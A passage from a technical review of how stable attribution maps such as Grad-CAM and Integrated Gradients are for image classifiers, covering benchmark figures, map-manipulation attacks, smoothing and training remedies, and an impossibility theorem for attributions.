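| Same score as an ordinary rank correlation, −1 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Published top-100 Jaccard index | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Features in common among the top 100 | at most about 48 | at most about 11 |

The conversion matters most for Integrated Gradients, where a correlation of 0.60 would be moderate agreement but 0.21 is weak. Sharing 11 features out of 100 is still far above chance, because each map has 150,528 values and two unrelated maps would usually share none.

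GradientSHAP scored close to Integrated Gradients, and LIME had the lowest combined score on all three datasets. Some of LIME's instability probably comes from its random sampling rather than the changes to the photographs.

### Why a coarse map is stable

Grad-CAM's stability comes largely from its low resolution. Each cell of its 7 × 7 grid covers so many pixels that small changes to single pixels tend to average out before the last layer. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare the grid to a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad patterns.

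If the feature that a network relies on moves 4 pixels to the right and the maps shift with it, a bright speck one pixel wide in an Integrated Gradients map no longer overlaps its old position. A Grad-CAM patch 32 pixels wide still covers 28 of its 32 old columns. The cells that Grad-CAM sets to zero can also raise the rank correlation between the maps from before and after the shift.

Grad-CAM can have a nearly perfect rank correlation and still lose half of its top 100 features, because those features cover a very small area. FASS stores three values per pixel, one for each colour. If Grad-CAM's single value is copied three times, its top 100 values cover only 33 or 34 pixels, at the peak of one smooth patch. A slight shift in the peak changes which pixels are in the top 100, even though the map looks the same.

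A fairer comparison would first average the Integrated Gradients map over the same 7 × 7 grid. This would probably remove some of the gap between the two methods, along with the fine detail that people use Integrated Gradients to see. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also acknowledge that FASS does not measure faithfulness.

### Problems with the FASS figures

When a photograph rotates by 15°, a correct map should rotate with it. FASS does not turn the second map back before comparing it with the first, so it counts this correct movement as instability. A point 100 pixels from the centre moves about 26 pixels, which is enough to misplace a speck in an Integrated Gradients map but less than the width of one Grad-CAM cell. The FASS paper notes that rotation breaks the alignment between maps but still concludes that geometric changes expose greater instability than noise does.

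Noise leaves everything in place, which makes it the better test. The supplement gives a combined score for each network, the average of the rank score, the Jaccard index and a measure of structural similarity. These are the scores for ImageNet:

| Network | Integrated Gradients, noise | Grad-CAM, noise | Integrated Gradients, rotation | Grad-CAM, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.642 | 0.877 | 0.471 | 0.726 |
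| DenseNet-121 | 0.642 | 0.915 | 0.466 | 0.761 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.613 | 0.897 | 0.483 | 0.779 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.768 | 0.822 | 0.497 | 0.762 |

Grad-CAM leads in every row. With noise, its lead is between 0.23 and 0.29 for the three convolutional networks but only about 0.05 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. So part of the advantage seems to depend on the architecture.

The table also shows that no network is the most stable under every method. With noise, ViT-B/16 has the highest score for Integrated Gradients and the lowest for Grad-CAM. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper, describes the same kind of reversal on chest X-rays, among three networks that all had an AUC (a measure of how well a classifier separates the classes) above 99%. InceptionV3 had the most stable maps with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 did with Grad-CAM++. Both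 methods are relatives of Grad-CAM. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude from their averages that the choice of method matters about twice as much as the choice of network. That can be true alongside these reversals, but anyone who claims that a network has stable explanations has to name the method.

The number of predictions that survived each change is harder to accept. On ImageNet, about 70% survived the noise, but fewer than 0.1% survived a sideways shift of 20 pixels, and the figures for brightening and JPEG compression are just as low. The researchers suggest that so few survived the shift because it leaves a black strip at the edge of the image. But rotation leaves black corners, and between 36% and 68% of predictions survived it. Compression adds no black areas, so this can't explain its result. An error in preparing these images is at least as likely as such extreme sensitivity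 in all four networks. Either way, the scores for shifts, brightening and compression rest on very few images.

The published averages also don't fit together:

- The paper gives an average survival rate of 63.3% for ImageNet across all five changes. The supplement's figures average only about 25%, and they reach 63.3% if one counts noise and rotation alone.
- For rotation, the paper gives an average of 30.9% across the three datasets, while the supplement's figures average 49.3%. Setting all the ImageNet values to zero gives 30.9%.
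- The paper states that at least 553 pairs of images survived in every condition. But 0.1% of its 40,000 ImageNet photographs is only 40.
- Grad-CAM's average combined score on ImageNet is 0.722, although the lowest score for any single network is 0.790.

The version on the website of the workshop that accepted the paper has the same tables.

The results for COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, have a separate problem. The researchers replaced each network's last layer with a new one for COCO's 80 categories but did not then train the networks on COCO. If the new layer kept its random weights, the maps explain predictions that are close to arbitrary.

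Grad-CAM's lead over Integrated Gradients on ImageNet is probably real, because it appears in every network and with both noise and rotation. The exact figures of 0.97 and 0.60 are much less certain.

### Medical images

*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues), a study led from the University of Genoa, tested both deliberately chosen and everyday changes to images on the same networks. The team applied eight attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, to four convolutional networks it had fine-tuned on photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays.

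The chosen changes could alter each pixel by at most 2 out of 255 and had to leave the prediction the same. Each method was tested on 100 images. One measure, agreement, first averages each map over neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 pixels, so that a speck which moves to the next pixel lowers the score only slightly. It then scales both maps to a total of 1 and compares how they distribute that total over the image, with identical maps scoring 1. Another measure, structural similarity, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern.

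These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Images | Integrated Gradients, agreement | Grad-CAM, agreement | Integrated Gradients, structural similarity | Grad-CAM, structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Retina | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Chest | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Integrated Gradients had the higher agreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, while each method had the higher structural similarity in about half of them. On this evidence, Integrated Gradients resists deliberately chosen changes somewhat better than Grad-CAM, but neither resists them well, even when the changes are a quarter of the size Ghorbani and colleagues used in their examples.

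Repetto and colleagues found SmoothGrad the most robust method overall. Even the plain gradient scored higher than Integrated Gradients on agreement for ResNet-50 and skin images (0.75 against 0.65), whereas Ghorbani and colleagues had found Integrated Gradients harder to disturb. The two studies used different networks, images and measures. Repetto and colleagues also discarded negative attributions, while Ghorbani and colleagues took absolute values.

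For everyday changes, the order of the two methods reversed. Repetto and colleagues lowered the contrast, compressed the images as JPEG files, or added speckle noise, a grainy pattern from sensors. They placed Grad-CAM among the four more robust methods and Integrated Gradients among the four less robust ones. Grad-CAM's agreement also depended heavily on the network. On skin images with ResNet-50, it was 0.90 after the loss of contrast, 0.74 after compression and 0.71 after speckle noise. With ConvNeXt, the figures were 0.68, 0.54 and 0.47.

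Repetto and colleagues don't mention excluding images whose predictions changed in this part of the study. Compression lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on skin images from 91% to 77%, so at least 14% of its predictions must have changed, and speckle noise lowered it to 73%. The maps for those images could reasonably differ because the predictions did. Lower contrast reduced accuracy by only one percentage point, so its figure of 0.90 is the most trustworthy of the three.

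The same accuracies cast further doubt on FASS. If ResNet-50 classified 91% of the skin images correctly before compression and 77% after it, at least 68% of its predictions stayed the same. A prediction can change in more ways with 1,000 classes than with seven, but that can hardly explain a fall to less than 0.1%.

Averaging could explain why Grad-CAM is relatively stable under everyday changes but not under deliberately chosen ones. Noise pushes the pixels under a cell in different directions, so much of its effect cancels. A chosen change pushes each pixel in the direction that lowers the cell's value, so the effects add up, and each cell that changes alters more than a thousand pixels of the map. Repetto and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a hospital that only needs its maps to survive file compression has some reason to prefer Grad-CAM, but an auditor who suspects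 the images were tampered with does not.

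## Whether the instability comes from the method or the network

Ghorbani and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image can transform its attribution map, but they trace this fragility to the network rather than the attribution method. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is at one exact input, and it is correct for both the original image and the changed one. In their view, the maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs between two images that look the same.

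The gradients of max(a, b) fit this defence, since (1, 0) is correct at (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) is correct at (0.99, 1.00).

Even a correct gradient can be useless to the person reading the map. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a clinician who examines the region that a map highlights in a malignant image, or looks for similar features in other patients. If the map for an indistinguishable image, which the network also labels malignant, highlights a different region, the clinician has no reason to examine one region rather than the other.

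The gradient of max(a, b) is also accurate only over very short distances. At (1.00, 0.99) it predicts that lowering a by 0.1 will lower the output by 0.1. The output actually falls by 0.01, because b is then the larger input. At (0.99, 1.00), lowering a by 0.1 has no effect. The function therefore responds almost identically to a change of this size at the two points, although its gradient is (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second. Making part of an X-ray look noticeably different involves changes of this size, so the gradient is a poor guide to what the output would do, and the cause is not a fault in the network.

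### Curvature

With a single input, the gradient changes by about the second derivative times the distance moved. With many inputs, the second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, H. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for input i changes as input j changes. For a score S and a small change δ to the input x:

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

In a linear model H is zero and the gradient map never changes. Some non-linearity is therefore necessary for instability, but a single non-linear unit isn't enough to reorder the features. If S = g(w·x), the gradient is g′(w·x) × w, and a small change to the input alters every feature's gradient by the same fraction:

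(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If S = ½(2a + b)², the gradient with respect to (a, b) is (6, 3) at (1, 1) and (6.4, 3.2) at (1.1, 1). Both components are about 7% larger at the second point, so the gradient for a is still twice the gradient for b. The map therefore looks the same once software rescales it for display.

The ranking of inputs by gradient can change only if the network has at least two units whose relative contributions can change. For example, the score ½a² + ½b² has the gradient (a, b). Moving from (1.0, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.0) ranks b above a, but the score is 0.905 at both points.

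Ghorbani and colleagues use the same formula to explain why larger images are more fragile. When w has length 1 and its d weights are equal in size, w·δ can be at most √d times the limit on each input's change. The same invisible change to each value can therefore have seven times as much effect on a unit that reads a photograph with 150,528 values as on one that reads a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072.

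In a network with one unit, the direction of input change that most affects the map also most affects the score, since both depend on w·δ. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the two directions generally differ in a simple network with several units. They also measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and conclude that the fragility of a map can be independent of the fragility of the prediction. This is why an attacker can rearrange a map without changing the predicted class.

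Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive limits on how far the two kinds of map can move when the model is a single unit. If C is the largest curvature of g, M its largest slope and x′ the baseline, the limits are:

- Gradient: C‖w‖² × ‖δ‖
- Integrated Gradients: (M‖w‖ + ½C‖w‖²‖x − x′‖) × ‖δ‖

Only the term with C comes from curvature, so the term with M remains even if the model is linear. Integrated Gradients measures contributions, and a slightly brighter pixel does contribute slightly more to a linear model's output. Some change in an Integrated Gradients map is therefore correct.

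A ReLU has no curvature except at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The gradient of a network built from ReLUs is therefore constant within each region of input space and changes abruptly at the region's edge, just as the gradient of max(a, b) changes on the line where a equals b.

### Drawing a chosen picture on the map

Ghorbani and colleagues moved the bright part of a map to a region they had picked. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made maps reproduce an entire target picture. The map of one manipulated photograph reads "this explanation was manipulated", and a photograph of a dog has the map of a cat.

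With I for the map, T for the target map and f for the network's outputs, they looked for the change δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖I(x + δ) − T‖² + γ × ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

The first part pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the outputs for all classes where they were, and γ sets the balance between them. The search took a few thousand steps per image.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 with six attribution methods, using 100 randomly selected ImageNet photographs for each. The methods included the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, but not Grad-CAM. The maps closely resembled their targets, and the altered images still looked like the originals. No predicted class changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks.

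Completeness does not prevent this attack, because it fixes only the sum of the attributions in an Integrated Gradients map. The attack changes how that sum is distributed across the pixels.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result with geometry. All the images to which a network gives the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface is nearly flat, the perpendicular direction hardly changes as one moves along it. If it bends sharply, a short move can turn the gradient a long way. They prove that, for gradients scaled to length 1, the change between two images on the surface is at most:

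largest curvature × distance along the surface

For max(a, b), the points with an output of 1 form a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The path along these points from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) goes up 0.01 to the corner, then left 0.01. It is only 0.02 long, but the curvature at the corner is infinite, so the limit allows any change. In ReLU networks, the surfaces of constant output are also made of flat pieces that meet in corners.

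### Rounding off the corners

Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the map with a smoother version of the network, in which softplus replaces each ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus is almost identical to ReLU when β is large and bends gently when β is small. Its greatest curvature is β/4, and the limit on how far the map can change is also proportional to β. They found that β = 1 works well in practice. Lowering β on manipulated images restored the original maps for all six methods. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but this is considerably harder.

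A network can calculate max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b). If softplus with β = 1 replaces the ReLU, the gradient becomes about (0.502, 0.498) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.498, 0.502) at (0.99, 1.00), so the map now barely changes between the two points. However, the smoothed function returns 1.69 at the first point, where the original returns 1.00, so the stable map belongs to a rather different function.

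In a deep network, such differences can accumulate until the output is useless. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50 with a smoother function. The network's attribution maps became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

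Dombrowski and colleagues use the smoothed network only to make the map. The original network still makes the predictions, so their method doesn't lower accuracy. But if the smoothed network's predictions are no better than guesses, its map can't explain the original network's predictions. Anyone who uses this method should also run the smoothed network on the image and check that it gives the same class with a similar score.

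### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad gets a similar effect without altering the network. It adds random noise to the image N times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) × Σ ∇S(x + noiseᵢ)

Suppose the noise added to a and b is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At (1.00, 0.99), the difference a − b is 0.01, and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14. So a is the larger input in about 53% of the noisy copies, and the averaged gradient is (0.53, 0.47). At (0.99, 1.00) the averaged gradient is (0.47, 0.53), a much smaller change than the plain gradient's move from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

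The values barely change, but the two features still swap order, so a distance-based stability measure would show a large improvement that rank correlation would not.

The averaged map is exactly the gradient of another function, the average of max(a, b) over the noise. At (1.00, 0.99) this function returns about 1.05. The averaged map predicts that lowering a alone by 0.1 will lower the output by about 0.05, which is closer to the true fall of 0.01 than the plain gradient's prediction of 0.1. It also predicts a fall of about 0.05 if b alone is lowered by 0.1, but the plain gradient correctly predicts no change.

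Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a single ReLU, averaging the gradient over noise with a suitable bell-shaped distribution gives the same gradient as softplus. More noise corresponds to a smaller softplus β. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but SmoothGrad and the softplus method produced similar-looking maps there. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 gradient computations, while the softplus method needs one.

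Using so few samples also adds instability. With 50 noisy copies, the estimate of 0.53 in the example would typically be off by about 0.07, which is more than the gap between a and b. So two runs on the same input could rank the features differently, unless the software reuses the same noise.

### Guarantees for individual pixels

Averaging over noise can also guarantee part of a map, through a technique called randomised smoothing. For each noisy copy, the software records whether a pixel is among the most important ones. It marks the pixel as important if this is so in more than half of the copies. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the pixel is important in a share p of the copies. Then the pixel keeps its mark under every change to the image shorter than:

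σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

For max(a, b) at (1.00, 0.50), with σ = 0.1, a is the larger input in 99.98% of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹ of that share is 3.54, so the guarantee covers changes up to a length of 0.1 × 3.54 = 0.354, which is also the distance to the nearest point where b equals a. At (1.00, 0.99) the guarantee covers changes only up to 0.007, so certification identifies fragile points without making them more stable.

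For large images, these guarantees cover only small changes. With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pixel that is important in 99.9% of copies, the limit is about 0.77. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, this allows a change of 0.002 in each, or half of one of the 255 intensity levels. Software also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. If a method marks the wrong pixel in every copy, the guarantee means only that small changes to the image will not correct the error.

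### Adversarial training

If the network's curvature causes the instability, another remedy is to train a network with less curvature. Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and trains the network on the altered image. This is meant to make predictions more robust, but it also makes the gradient maps less noisy, and the outlines of the object often appear in them.

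In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) explain part of this with a linear classifier. Its score for an image x is z·x, so the gradient of the score is z, and the sign of the score determines the prediction. The smallest change to x that reverses the prediction has length |z·x| / ‖z‖, which is largest when z points in the same direction as x. For this classifier, the prediction is therefore harder to reverse when the gradient looks more like the image.

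They then trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying how strongly they penalized large gradients. Networks that were harder to fool generally had gradients that looked more like the image, although the relation levelled off for the digits and didn't hold for every image.

Etmann and colleagues warn against equating a map's resemblance to the image with interpretability. Resemblance makes a map more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. In a picture of a digit, the black background adds nothing to their measure of resemblance, even if the network relies on the absence of a stroke there. The measure also changes with how the image's colours are stored.

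In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on 12 ImageNet networks. Gradient-based maps, including those from Integrated Gradients, located the object significantly better on adversarially trained networks, but Grad-CAM maps did not. This fits the curvature explanation, because Grad-CAM's coarse grid already averages away much of the noise.

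Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.15% to 56.25%, and the other four architectures lost between 11 and 21 percentage points. Networks trained on both ordinary and adversarial images kept an accuracy of about 77%, but their maps were no better than those of networks trained only on adversarial images.

Nourelahi and colleagues also found that two popular tests of faithfulness give opposite results for these networks. With every group of attribution methods, adversarially trained networks did better on the deletion test and ordinary ones did better on the insertion test. They trace this to how confident the networks are. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave its predictions an average probability of 0.56, against 0.89 for the ordinary one. A less confident network scores lower on both tests, and a lower score is better for deletion but worse for insertion.

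### Smoothing the network's internal patterns

Bhusal and colleagues add a second step to adversarial training. After the first block of layers, they blur each feature map slightly, mix the blurred maps and add the result to the originals. The blur is meant to suppress sudden local changes inside the network before they reach the gradient.

They compared networks with ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the blur. Adversarial training made the maps steadier under random noise, and adding the blur made them steadier still. Their other stability measure divides the change in the map by the change in the network's outputs, so lower is better. The table gives this measure for plain gradient maps. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

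| Images | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Map change per output change | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Map change per output change | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette | Map change per output change | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

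Adversarial training made this measure worse on all three datasets. The blur recovered some of the loss, but the ordinary network still had the best value on all three. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a real trade-off, in which the maps change even though the outputs hardly do. Part of the effect may instead come from how the measure is calculated. Adversarial training makes the outputs change less, so the ratio of map change to output change can rise even if the maps are no less stable than before.

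They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from the three kinds of network on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement that the explanation made them trust the classification received an average rating of 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with the blur. When the students saw the maps side by side, 58% found the one from the network with the blur easiest to understand.

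These ratings measure plausibility. The students saw images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On these datasets, the networks they trusted most were about 10 percentage points less accurate than the ones they trusted least.

### Training with larger steps

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that raising the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights, reduces curvature with less computation. For a single weight θ with an error of ½cθ², where c is the curvature, each step at learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηc. If ηc is greater than 2, the weight moves further from the minimum at every step. Training with a learning rate of 0.1 therefore can't settle where the curvature is above 20, and it ends up in a flatter region.

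This is curvature with respect to the weights, while the stability of a map depends on curvature with respect to the pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that reducing one tends to reduce the other, but their proof relies on assumptions that real networks meet at best approximately. One is that the error is smooth, which isn't true of a ReLU network.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained networks from scratch on ImageNette and searched for the small change that would turn each map furthest. A sensitivity of 0 means the map didn't turn at all, and the maximum is about 2.

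| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother units added afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

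For ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to turning the map by about 35°, and 0.10 to about 6°. The larger learning rate achieved this reduction with no extra computation, while the penalty on gradients made training about four times slower. The vision transformer had little instability to remove.

Greater stability therefore doesn't have to mean lower accuracy. Adversarial training didn't lower accuracy here either, perhaps because Mehrpanah and colleagues kept the ordinary images in the training set. But the starting accuracy of 77% is low for ten easy classes, on which Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary network reached 96.3%. It isn't clear whether a larger learning rate would help a network that is already well trained. Mehrpanah and colleagues haven't yet tried it on the full ImageNet dataset or on networks that start from existing weights.

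Like conversion to B-cos, all of these remedies produce a different network, whose maps can't explain the original's predictions. When ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76% to 56%, at least a fifth of its predictions have changed. The change doesn't matter to a hospital that is still choosing a network, and stable maps may be a reason to prefer one candidate. But retraining doesn't help an investigator explain a decision that a network has already made.

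### Spreading the credit more evenly

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* leaves the network alone and changes how Integrated Gradients divides the credit. At each step from the baseline to the image, the score changes by some amount. The new method gives pixel i this share of the change, where gᵢ is its gradient and the sum runs over all pixels:

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

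The temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads credit across pixels. For two pixels with gradients of 3 and 1, a temperature of 3 gives shares of 0.94 and 0.06, while a temperature of 1,000 gives 0.502 and 0.498. The part of a map's instability that comes from changes in these shares has an upper bound proportional to 1/τ, so a high enough temperature removes nearly all of it. But the map is then stable because every pixel has nearly the same attribution, which leaves almost no information about the individual pixels.

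The paper recommends a temperature of about 3. On ResNet-101, the largest change in the map under random perturbations was 0.000086, compared with 0.687 for Integrated Gradients. Much of this roughly 8,000-fold improvement reflects the scale of the numbers, because dividing a total evenly over 150,528 values makes each value, and any change in it, tiny. Dividing the change by the size of the map gives 1.07 against 30.3, a 28-fold improvement. On ViT-Base, the improvement is about 1,600-fold before this adjustment and about 4-fold after it.

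Even the relative measure makes maps with a large constant part look more stable. If a map goes from (0.3, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.3), the change is 89% of the map's original length. Adding 10 to every value reduces this to 2%, although the order of the features still reverses. Rank correlation avoids this problem because adding a constant does not change the ranks.

In deletion and insertion tests, the new method did about as well as the best alternatives. These tests also use only the ranking of the attribution values, so their results don't depend on whether the values are nearly equal. In most comparisons, however, the new method's maps overlapped more with the labelled objects than the other methods' maps did.

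The formula also breaks one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients. A pixel that never affects the score has a gradient of 0, but exp(0) is 1, so the pixel still gets a share of the credit. If the only other pixel had a gradient of 3 and the temperature were 3, that share would be about 5%.

### Stability against faithfulness

A method that returns the same map for every input is perfectly stable, but its map explains nothing about any one prediction. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares several attribution methods and raises the open question of whether useful methods also have to give up faithfulness to become stable. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful, while Integrated Gradients was among the less stable methods but more faithful than SmoothGrad.

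The faithfulness test replaces random sets of pixels with baseline values and checks whether the output falls by an amount that matches the pixels' attributions. This suits Integrated Gradients, which measures contributions from a baseline. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient are both at a disadvantage because they measure sensitivity to small changes, but the plain gradient still did better than SmoothGrad.

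*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* reports similar results. In its main comparison, SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score, a measure of faithfulness, on all six networks. On ResNet-101, for example, it scored 0.18, against 0.40 for Integrated Gradients. But its maps overlapped more with the labelled object than Integrated Gradients' maps did on all six networks. Averaging over noise seems to make maps more plausible but, in these tests, less faithful.

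Bhusal and colleagues found no such consistent loss with their blurred networks. On a test that removes pixels and measures the fall in accuracy, where higher is better, Integrated Gradients scored 0.49 on CIFAR-10 with the blur and 0.42 with ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, it scored 0.28 with the blur and 0.32 without. The trade-off may therefore come from smoothing the map rather than from stability in general. However, each score measures how faithful a map is to the network that produced it, so the scores with and without the blur describe different networks.

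### Measures that blame the method for the network

Kiourti and colleagues mainly argue that most stability measures assume two images which look alike should have similar maps, even though the network may not treat the images as alike. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 per value to a CIFAR-10 photograph, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. If the maps change as well, a stability measure counts a weakness of the network as a fault of the attribution method.

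Keeping only copies with the same predicted class, as the FASS benchmark does, solves part of this problem. Kiourti and colleagues go further and require the score to stay close too:

|S(x) − S(x̃)| ≤ d and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ r

Here x̃ is the altered image, and d and r are limits that the researchers set. For each image, they train a small generator network to produce altered versions that meet these conditions. Their measure is the average distance between the original image's map and the maps of the altered versions.

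To test the new measure, Kiourti and colleagues trained two networks on each of three datasets, stopping one of each pair early. On CIFAR-10, the network stopped early reached 56.9% accuracy and the other reached 83.9%. Under an older measure, Integrated Gradients was the least stable method for the more accurate CIFAR-10 network and the fourth most stable for the less accurate one. Under the new measure, the methods ranked in the same order for both networks on all three datasets. The researchers conclude that the new measure assesses the method independently of the network.

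A constant ranking doesn't prove this. The measure uses plain distances, so the scale of each method's attributions alone may keep the order the same. The limit on the score is also loose. In the examples, the score can change by up to 5, enough to multiply the odds of one class over another by about 150.

More importantly, two images can have the same score for different reasons. If the network switches from using the grass to using the fence in the cat photograph but the "cat" score stays the same, the map is right to change, yet the new measure counts the change as instability in the method. It makes the same error with max(a, b), since the output is 1.00 at both points.

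Looking at the values inside the network distinguishes the two cases. When the network switches from grass to fence, the values in the layers that detect them change a great deal, so a large change in the map is justified. When max(a, b) switches from a to b, the internal values b and ReLU(a − b) change only from 0.99 and 0.01 to 1.00 and 0, but the gradient reverses. This instability comes from using the gradient to estimate the effect of larger changes.

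## What one map says about other inputs

Even a stable attribution map for one input may not support conclusions about a changed version of that input or about other inputs. Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application and the applicant's credit score has a large attribution. The applicant may conclude that a higher score would have helped, and the bank may conclude that its network relies on credit scores in general.

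### Equal attributions, opposite effects

Take two networks with a single input x:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the outputs of f and g both go from 0 to 1, so Integrated Gradients gives x an attribution of 1 in each. The gradient of g is 3 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second, which averages to 1. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.9. The attribution alone doesn't show whether raising x will raise or lower the output.

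Networks that behave identically near the input can also get opposite attributions. Let h(x) be 2 − 3x up to x = 0.5 and x after that, so h equals f for every x above 0.5. But h(0) is 2 and f(0) is 0, so the attribution is 1 − 2 = −1 for h and 1 − 0 = 1 for f.

An attribution of zero doesn't mean that a feature has no effect either. The function |x − 0.5| equals 0.5 at both 0 and 1, so the attribution is 0, yet raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.1. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

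The attributions of f and g correctly show that both outputs would fall by 1 if x were set to its baseline value. When features interact, attributions can be wrong even about the effect of resetting one input. For x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients attributes 0.5 to each input, but setting either one to 0 lowers the output by 1.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem affects every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They need only a limited form of linearity. If a network's output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. By completeness, that attribution is the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, so it doesn't depend on the function's slope at the input.

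Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature raises the score or lowers it. The user looks at the attributions and applies some rule, such as answering "raises" whenever the feature's attribution is positive. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly answers "raises", for whichever network of that kind the rule handles worst.
- Sensitivity is the probability that it correctly answers "lowers", again for the network it handles worst.

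The theorem states that, for any rule based only on the attributions:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. Always answering "lowers" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both strategies reach the limit without using the attributions, so no rule that uses them can guarantee a better result than guessing.

One of the theorem's two assumptions is that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.05 and the question concerns changes of up to 0.1, a black baseline is inside that range and the theorem doesn't apply. It usually applies to brighter pixels.

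The other assumption is that the possible networks include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions. The assumption fails for a class that contains only linear models, where the attribution determines the slope. If x rises from 0 to 2 and gets an attribution of 6, the slope must be 3 everywhere.

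The proof builds a network with any desired behaviour near the input and any attribution. Suppose the output should be 2 − x for x between 0.5 and 1.5, and the attribution at x = 1 should be 7. The output at x = 1 is 1, so the output at the baseline, x = 0, has to be 1 − 7 = −6. A straight line from there to the output of 1.5 at x = 0.5 has a slope of 15. For an attribution of 1, the slope is 3, which gives the function g.

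One can therefore always build two networks with the same attribution, one whose score rises with the feature and one whose score falls. A rule based only on the attribution can't distinguish them. If it outputs "lowers" with probability q, its specificity is at most 1 − q and its sensitivity is at most q, so their sum is at most 1.

### When the plain gradient does better

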